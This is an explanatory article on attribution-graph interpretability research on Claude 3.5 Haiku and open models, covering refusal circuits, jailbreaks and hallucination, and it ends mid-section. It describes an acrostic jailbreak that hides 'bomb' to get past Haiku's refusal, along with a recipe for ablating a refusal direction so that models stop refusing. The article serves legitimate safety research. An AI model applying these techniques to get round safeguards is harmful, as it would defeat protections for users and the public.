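# What attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models have shown about AI safety

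## What is an attribution graph, and how is one made?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a language model that lead from a specific prompt to a specific next word. Its nodes represent parts of the computation, many of which match a concept that a person can name. Each arrow has a number showing how strongly one part raises or lowers another. Attribution graphs are a technique from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings.

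Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two companion papers on the technique in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it, largely on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, released in October 2024. Most of the claims relevant to safety come from the work on Haiku, including explanations of why the model refuses harmful requests and how it comes to invent facts.

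The simplest case in the Haiku paper is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku completes it with "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have seen a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. Both would produce "Austin", so the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

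### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and produces new text one token at a time. Haiku, like nearly every large language model, is a transformer, which is a network of many stacked layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it.

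Attention layers move information between token positions, so the computation at the word "is" can use information stored at "Dallas". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, passing its residual stream through a large set of simple units called neurons. After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

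We can rarely understand a model by interpreting its active neurons one by one, because a typical neuron has many unrelated roles. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron and instead spreads each one over many neurons.

Researchers get round this by training a second network to represent the neurons' activity with far more units, with a penalty for using many at once. These units are called features, and they often match something people can name. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found four features that are most active on the exact word "capital", and others that respond more broadly. One of these responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and garbled German.

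A researcher labels a feature by reading the snippets of text on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to promote particular outputs, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them depends more on judgement.

### Training the stand-in network

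The second network, in Anthropic's version, is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, while the better-known sparse autoencoder only reproduces its own input. Because a transcoder's features replace the layer's computation, a researcher can trace how one feature influences another without going through the neurons in between.

The CLT has a set of features at every layer. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. An encoder matrix turns it into feature activations:

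$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ is a direction to which one feature responds. The JumpReLU function sets every value below a threshold to zero and lets the rest through, so that $a^\ell$ consists almost entirely of zeros. Decoder matrices then rebuild the output of each MLP layer from the active features:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

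Here $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the CLT's estimate of $y^\ell$, the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer", because a feature that reads at layer 3 contributes to the estimates for layer 3 and every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each.

Training minimises two quantities together. One is the reconstruction error, and the other is a penalty on activity:

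$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\right\| \cdot a_i^\ell\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vector prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate. The researchers don't supply a list of concepts, so what the features represent results from these two pressures.

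A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, lets each feature write only to the layer it reads from. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs at 10 million features each and found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next, while the CLT combined them into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but the original model may contain such a chain, in which case the CLT graph hides it.

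The team trained CLTs of several sizes, with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest Haiku run used about 16 billion tokens of text. The Haiku training data also included data from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model into an assistant, which the 18-layer model never went through. On an average token, about 235 of Haiku's 30 million features are active, and their combined reconstruction has a normalised error of about 22%.

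### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP layers replaced by the CLT's estimates. It is only a loose copy. For the 18-layer model, the best CLT's replacement model picked the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. The researchers had excluded trivial prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers feed into later layers and grow.

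For that reason the researchers don't trace the replacement model as it stands. They build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happened inside, then make two adjustments:

- At every layer and token they add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. Each of these corrections becomes an error node in the graph. An error node influences other nodes, but it has no inputs and no interpretation.
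- They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values recorded in the original run. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. They freeze the scaling factors of the normalisation steps in the same way.

After this, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

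Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph shows the information that attention moves between positions in the text, but not why the model attended to those positions. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will continue with "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier word that followed "Aunt". Haiku's graph for this prompt shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended there. Researchers call the part that the graph captures the "OV circuit" and the part it leaves out the "QK circuit".

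### Computing the edges

With attention and normalisation frozen and the MLP layers replaced, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication, which means that a researcher can split the input to any feature exactly into the contributions of earlier nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. For a source node $s$ that is a feature and a target $t$ in a later layer, the edge weight is

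$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source writes a vector at each layer, and the matrix $J$ carries it along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and token position. The formula computes how far each resulting vector points in the direction the target responds to, and adds up the results over layers.

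The total input to a feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a "Dallas" feature contributes another 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the "say Austin" feature receives 2.5 in total. The graph accounts for all of this input, but nobody can interpret the source of the −0.5.

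Where no attention lies between the two features, $J$ drops out and the virtual weight is the same on every prompt. These constant weights could in principle provide a map of the whole model rather than of one prompt at a time, but interference makes them hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together and whose connection never matters. Ameisen and colleagues had some success when they restricted the map to a narrow task such as two-digit addition, or weighted the connections by how often the features are active together. They still found the global connections mostly hard to understand, and graphs for single prompts remain the main product.

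### Pruning and grouping

A raw graph is far too big to look at. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The remedy is to rank the nodes by their influence on the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. The pruning procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $M$. Its entries give the influence along single steps, $M^2$ gives the influence along two-step paths, and so on, so the total over all paths is

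$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues say these thresholds are arbitrary and that they picked them by hand to keep the graphs readable and reasonably complete. The choice affects what a reader sees. One graph of an acronym prompt had 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a setting that pruned less.

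Pruned graphs can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers merge features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, when the model completes an acronym, three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merge them because only the word's first letter matters for this task and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. They tried to automate the grouping but found no automatic method good enough to use. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, they say, an experienced reader can spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

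### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the procedure to the Dallas prompt and grouped the nodes of the resulting graph into a handful of supernodes. Features for the word "Dallas", and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. These features vary, and one responds mainly to text about the state's law and government, but all relate to Texas and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through a group of "say Austin" features.

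The graph contains the two steps a person would take. It also contains an edge that goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", skipping Texas. Haiku seems to use both the reasoning and the shortcut in parallel.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues raised, lowered or swapped features inside the original model and checked whether its behaviour changed as the graph predicted. They fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set it to minus two times its normal activity. Their procedure holds the MLP outputs at their altered values through a chosen range of layers, then lets the model run normally. Within that range, agreement with the graph's direct edges is guaranteed and so is not evidence for the graph, which is why they put the most weight on the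 model's final output.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Its most likely answers were Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

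A swap experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, got a matching graph that went through California to Sacramento, and noted which features made up the California group. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and injected the California ones at twice their strength. Haiku gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". Damage to a network can spoil an answer for many reasons, but here the graph predicted a specific new answer that a model that had merely memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would not be expected to produce.

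Other swaps worked too, with more force in some cases:

| Features put in place of Texas | Injection strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The authors suspect that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates. The eightfold cases are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a push that large may take it well outside its usual range. None of the swaps measures how much the Texas route and the shortcut each contribute when nobody intervenes.

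### Graphs outside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps Haiku's weights private, so nobody outside the company can recompute the Haiku graphs. Outsiders can still apply the method to models with public weights, and the tools for that are now fairly good.

The main public tool for making attribution graphs is circuit-tracer, a free software library. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of its Fellows programme, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, divide the work into training the transcoders, finding the circuit, displaying and annotating it, and intervening on it. The library does all but the first. Given a prompt, it traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten, and shows the result in the same interface that the Anthropic papers used. People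 who don't write code can make graphs on Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research for exploring the insides of models.

The software index PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, as it stood in May 2026 for version 0.5.0, listed transcoders for these models (the sizes count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model):

| Model family | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
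| Gemma-3 (Google) | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 billion | cross-layer |

That version came from a fork of the project, so the main repository may differ in detail. Gemma-3 support also relies on a part of the software that the page describes as experimental.

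The compute needed to train a CLT probably explains why several of these families have only the simpler transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion version would take about 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their own open library to train a CLT of about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 in 17 hours on eight such chips.

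People checked the Dallas result early. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, EleutherAI and Goodfire, report a graph of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on a reworded version of the prompt. It also had Texas features leading to "say Austin" features, with shortcut paths beside them. They describe independent reimplementations by EleutherAI and Goodfire, and count over 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia by then. They conclude that the replications recovered many of the original findings, though small models show less exciting behaviour and some parts of the graphs remain uninterpretable. They call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion, but not directly how it stores facts about capitals in general.

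One recent extension addresses the problem of frozen attention, which the Aunt Sally example illustrates. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for one model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3. These graphs have an extra type of node for attention, and selecting one shows which features at two positions led the model to attend from one position to the other.

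## What did the graphs show about refusals and a jailbreak?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for a request that Haiku refuses and for a jailbreak that partly works on it. They could explain the refusal fairly well. The jailbreak was harder to explain, largely because they needed to know why certain features stayed inactive, and an attribution graph includes only active features.

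### Bleach and ammonia

In the refusal example, Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. It will write an advertisement for either product on its own, so neither word is enough to trigger a refusal. The prompt doesn't mention the danger, so Haiku has to infer it from the combination.

Haiku's refusals usually open with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the word "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse. In the graph, features for "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. That group activates features for a harmful request from a human, which activate features for an assistant refusing. The refusal features then promote "I" as the opening word. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the later groups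 are fuzzy. Features for the chat labels that mark one speaker as the human and the other as the assistant also feed into the chain.

The graph also has negative edges. Features for warning the user receive some input, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favored Haiku's stock apology so strongly that the model suppresses a warning that might otherwise have been appropriate.

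To test the graph, they suppressed one group at a time, setting it to minus two or minus three times its normal activity, and recorded Haiku's most likely reply:

- With the danger group suppressed, the refusal chain weakened and Haiku wrote the advertisement. It did add a warning later on, because the intervention didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply.
- With the "harmful request" group suppressed, Haiku no longer refused outright, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
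- With the chat-format features suppressed, Haiku skipped the apology and warned the user straight away.

The safety notice is the most informative of these results, because Haiku could lose the step that turns danger into refusal and still write as though the mixture were dangerous. If Haiku had a single "this is bad" signal, suppressing any part of the chain should have had much the same effect. The immediate warning is also good evidence, because the negative edges predicted it and the refusal alone gave no reason to expect it. Still, these results come from one prompt with one reply per condition, and the interventions were strong.

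### From one refusal to 200

To find out whether Haiku handles other harms in the same way, Lindsey and colleagues examined the constant weights between features. They traced connections backwards from a general "harmful request" feature, and many led to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These features are active on all kinds of text, not only in chats. The general feature's forward connections led to refusal features in later layers.

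They then made a graph for each of 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the constant weights. The researchers compared what these features write into the model and found that they fell loosely into several clusters. They take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

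From this, the researchers propose that a model learns many separate concepts of harm during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In their account, fine-tuning then connects these concepts to a new, general one, "harmful request", which triggers the refusal. Two observations support this account. The features for specific harms are mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while the general features are mostly active when a human in a chat asks for something harmful. And when the team trained transcoders on pretraining data alone, very few refusal features appeared.

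The transcoder result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a transcoder learns features only for things that appear in its training data, and pretraining data has few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a request. A transcoder trained on that data would probably miss refusal features even if the model had them. Comparing one model's connections before and after fine-tuning would be a better test. For now, the hypothesis is plausible and fits the graphs.

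### A direction, a cone and a set of features

Refusal already had a popular explanation before the Haiku work. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argued that one direction in the residual stream controls it. The recipe is simple, and researchers still use it: *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to 8-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families. Collect a set of prompts that the model refuses and a set that it answers. Record the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for each prompt and average it within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

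$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{answered}}$$

Call the same vector scaled to length one $\hat{r}$. To delete the direction from an activation $h$, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (\hat{r}^{\top} h)\,\hat{r}$$

For example, if a residual stream had only two numbers, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the part of $h$ along $\hat{r}$ would have size 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Deleting it would leave $h - 7\hat{r}$ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Any later layer that reads along $\hat{r}$ would then get zero.

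When Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction $r$ at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

Later work complicated this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for cones, which are sets of the form

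$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are vectors at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone has to strengthen refusal. A cone with one dimension is just the single direction of Arditi and colleagues. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it covered, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Lindsey and colleagues consider their clusters consistent with a cone, but the agreement is fairly loose. Both results are evidence against a single on-off signal. However, the clusters are groups of features that write similar things, and no one has shown that they line up with the edges of a cone in Haiku.

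*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps to reconcile the two views. It covers 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. However, steering along any of these directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and answering harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that this is because the different kinds share a core of refusal features and add their own features that affect the style of the refusal. So a single direction can control refusal even though the mechanism behind it has many parts.

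The single direction takes much less work to find than an attribution graph, and it's the better tool for someone who only wants to turn refusal up or down. Unlike the bleach graph, though, it doesn't show what in a request led to the refusal. Suppressing three different groups in that graph gave three different replies that fit the groups' labels.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) examines where in a prompt refusal begins, including in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiments copy internal activity from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, a few layers at a time, and measure how close the model comes to opening with "I'm sorry". In the three examples shown for this model, the main trigger is the token that names the harmful concept, such as "hack" or "steal". The signal then passes to the tokens just after it, in the intermediate layers.

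Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate direction for refusal at a token after it. Haiku seems to have a similar layout. Its "harmful request" features often fire on the line breaks between the user's message and the reply.

### A forbidden word spelled in initials

In the jailbreak, the user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a few unrelated words, then asks Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. This only partly works. Haiku writes the word and a sentence of partial instructions, then writes "However" and refuses.

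Lindsey and colleagues first traced the direct question, which Haiku refuses at once. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those lead to the harmful-request features and then the refusal features, and Haiku begins its answer with "I". In the disguised version, this chain fails at several points.

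Haiku's first output is the forbidden word, but the graph suggests that Haiku hasn't decoded the word internally. Several small operations run in parallel, each taking the first letter of one word and promoting outputs with that letter in the right place. Their results combine only in the scores for the next token. The graph shows no step that combines them into a representation of a bomb, so the refusal features have nothing to respond to at this point.

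Haiku's mistakes fit this account. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it gets the end wrong and writes something like "BOMH". The researchers didn't expect to find that one group of letter features didn't contribute positively to the correct output, and they think the errors reflect this.

Haiku still doesn't refuse after it has assembled and written the word. The most likely next word is "To", at 87%, which opens a sentence that repeats the request and begins to answer it. Features for giving instructions produce this opening, and the next few words come from copying and basic grammar. Features about explosives are active, but features about making explosives aren't. The researchers found two plausible harm-related features active on the word, but they reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak activation on the direct question.

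The researchers inferred that Haiku hadn't connected the topic, a bomb, with the request for instructions. To test this, they took a "make a bomb" feature that becomes active slightly later, after Haiku has restated the request, and activated it at the word "bomb" at 10 times its later strength. The harmful-request features became active, "I" became the most likely next word, with a probability of 85%, and Haiku refused immediately.

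The comparison experiment used features that respond to the word "bomb" in general contexts. Lindsey and colleagues tried a range of strengths, and none made refusal the most likely outcome. In the case they illustrate, at 50 times the feature's activity, the probability of an immediate refusal rose from almost nothing to 6%. This makes the positive result much more convincing, because it rules out the idea that any large push on a bomb-related feature would produce a refusal. The tenfold push is still large, so it shows that a very strong "make a bomb" representation is enough to trigger a refusal, but not that its absence was the only reason for Haiku's failure.

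### Why the refusal waits for a new sentence

When Haiku has repeated the request in its own words, the "making a bomb" features are about 80% as active as they are when a user asks the question directly. Haiku still has only about a 5% chance of refusing immediately, and it mostly finishes the sentence it has started.

Haiku can still avoid giving specifics at the next word, and in about 30% of completions it does so by becoming vague and declining to give them. After it names the first ingredient, it is very unlikely to stop before the end of the clause or sentence. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each step and found that Haiku almost always continued, often with more than 99% probability.

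Haiku begins its refusal after the full stop. In the graph, harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features to promote "However" as the next word, with a probability of 59%. A second group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes a direct "I". This suggests that Haiku was ready to refuse before the sentence ended and that the new sentence gave it a grammatical place to do so.

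The test of this gave contradictory results. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features and kept attention fixed, Haiku dropped "However" and refused directly, with an 81% probability of "I" as the next word. When they let attention respond to the same change, Haiku carried on with the instructions instead of refusing, with a 98% probability of "then" as the next word.

So the "new sentence" features do affect refusal, mainly by changing attention, and they seem to determine whether Haiku refuses at all. Because the graph holds attention fixed, someone who had only the graph and the fixed-attention test would have concluded that these features determine only how Haiku phrases its refusal.

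Attention probably matters to the earlier failure too. Haiku has to use attention to join "bomb" to "how to make". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this step failed, and their "make a bomb" intervention restored the refusal only when they let attention change. But the graph can't show why Haiku attended to the wrong places.

The graph also can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive, because an inactive feature has no node or edges to trace. The researchers had to look up the activity of likely features by hand and compare it with their activity on the direct question to see what was missing. This gap matters for work on jailbreaks, because a jailbreak succeeds only when the model doesn't refuse.

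### How far does one jailbreak generalise?

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies only as proof that a mechanism exists in some context, and they expect different jailbreaks to work differently. Their results support this caution, since a slight change to the jailbreak's wording made Haiku refuse with high probability as soon as it had restated the request. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a near-identical prompt that Haiku refuses by a different route, and error nodes hide the cause.

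The acrostic also depends on hiding the harmful request, but many jailbreaks state the request in plain words, so a failure to decode it can't explain why they work. Zhao and colleagues found that under some jailbreaks a model may still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it. This is roughly the reverse of the acrostic, where Haiku was slow to represent the harm and refused soon after it did. Refusal can therefore fail in at least two ways, and the Haiku graphs show one of them.

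The part about grammar and momentum is more likely to be general. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Their attack leaves the request readable and adds an automatically optimised string of characters, which gets the model to begin its answer with "Sure". They used 100 examples to look for the circuit that produces this opening. Their circuit consists of connections between whole attention and MLP components rather than labelled features. It includes 5% of the model's 1.6 million such connections, or about 80,000, which is far too many for a person to read.

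They removed the circuit only while the model chose its first word, then let the intact model write the rest. As a baseline, they replaced the first word with a random one. The table gives the share of 50 test prompts the model then refused, both for requests about hacking and theft and for a broader mix of harmful requests.

| First word comes from | Hacking and theft | Broader mix |
|---|---|---|
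| A random choice | 28% | 30% |
| The model without the circuit for the first word of compliance | 36% | 54% |
| The model without the circuit for the first three words | 48% | 80% |

Even a random first word leads to a refusal in almost a third of cases, which suggests that the attack works largely by getting the model to start agreeably. This fits what happened in Haiku, which had trouble stopping mid-sentence once it had begun to comply. Altering the circuit produces more refusals than a random first word does, but it isn't clear how much of the gain is specific to jailbreaks. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test whether the altered model still answers harmless requests. They also report that it often began with repeated tokens and almost always collapsed to the same output. Some of the extra refusals may therefore come from general damage to the model.

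In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to Anthropic's on the same Llama model. They trained per-layer transcoders with 4,096 features each and built 30 pairs of graphs. Each pair had one graph for a harmless prompt and one for an attack. The attacks included role-play and questions that shift gradually from an innocent topic to a dangerous one. Four of the 30 attacks worked.

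Wagle and colleagues then compared the graphs in each pair to see which differences correlated with a successful attack. One measure, "path rerouting", correlated with success at r = 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). It is the average change in weight under attack across the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph. The number of features that faded under attack had no significant correlation with success (r = −0.127). They conclude that jailbreaks route computation around the safety features instead of switching them off.

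The design doesn't support this conclusion very well. The comparison prompt in each pair is harmless, such as a question about cooking techniques, so safety features probably aren't active on it and the attack has little to suppress. Consistent with this, 23 of the 30 pairs had a suppression count of zero. A fair comparison would use the same harmful request asked directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did. The success labels are also doubtful, since one of the four "successful" replies opens with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical.

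Wagle and colleagues also tried to undo the four successful attacks by switching off the three strongest newly appeared features in each, but this never restored the refusal. They take this to mean that the attacks spread their effects over many features. That may be right, but their transcoders could also have missed the important ones. The transcoders approximated the model poorly. The KL divergence between their predictions and the original model's, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, so the features alone reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour.

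Lindsey and colleagues added a missing feature, whereas Wagle and colleagues removed new ones, so this isn't a failed repeat of the "make a bomb" experiment. A closer match would be to find the features that the direct request activates but the jailbreak doesn't, and add them back. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* describes the reverse approach, a search in 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. The search starts from a refusal direction and looks for features related to it. Its results concern the features that a refusal depends on, which are only part of what a jailbreak has to overcome.

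Better tools for the full experiment now exist. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, including versions for chat-tuned models meant for studying jailbreaks and refusals. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. Repeating the Haiku analysis with these would require a far weaker model, which may not be able to solve the acrostic.

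## What did the graphs show about why a model makes things up?

Haiku also apologises and declines when it lacks the information to answer a harmless question. Lindsey and colleagues traced these refusals too, and used them to explain hallucination, which is when a language model states something false as fact.

Pretraining encourages hallucination because it teaches a model to continue text plausibly. When the text is about someone the model knows nothing about, a plausible continuation still names a birthplace or a job. Fine-tuning then trains the assistant to admit ignorance. So the researchers looked first for the mechanism that prevents hallucination, and then for how it fails.

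### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The main example is the name Michael Batkin, which has no sporting record for Haiku to recall. Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when there are no chat labels around it. When a user in a chat asks for a one-word answer to which sport he plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

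Tracing back from the first word of that apology shows two competing pathways. In one, features for sports push towards naming a sport. The other, which is stronger, goes through a group of "can't answer" features, which are usually active when an assistant questions the user's premise or says it has too little information.

Features that are active in almost any chat between a human and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" group, so they push Haiku towards refusal whatever the question is. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is the default. The pickleball answer fits this, since Haiku guessed when the chat labels were missing.

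A group of "unknown name" features also makes Haiku more likely to decline to answer. Both the pieces of the name "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these features, which suggests that Haiku treats names as unfamiliar by default.

If Haiku declines by default, something has to switch that off when it knows the answer. To test this, the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and Haiku correctly answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active. Two groups of features inhibited them, one for known answers and one for known entities (people or things the model has information about). Features specific to Michael Jordan activated both groups.

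### Why the researchers needed pairs of prompts

On its own, the Jordan graph, traced in the usual way, shows how Haiku arrived at "Basketball", through Jordan features and a more general route that the word "sport" triggers. It doesn't show why Haiku didn't apologise, because the features that would have produced an apology are mostly inactive, as they were in the bomb jailbreak.

The researchers used the Batkin prompt to find features that were active for an unfamiliar name and might have been active for Jordan. They could then add those features to the Jordan graph and trace their inputs, because the sum of a feature's incoming edges can be calculated even when it falls below the feature's threshold.

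The drawback is that someone has to think of the right comparison first. The researchers suspected that the model would handle famous and obscure names differently, and they could write two questions that differed only in a surname. For many mistakes, there is no obvious matching question to write.

### Pushing the circuit in both directions

If the account is right, activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt should switch off the apology and make Haiku invent an answer. With those features active, Haiku did name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

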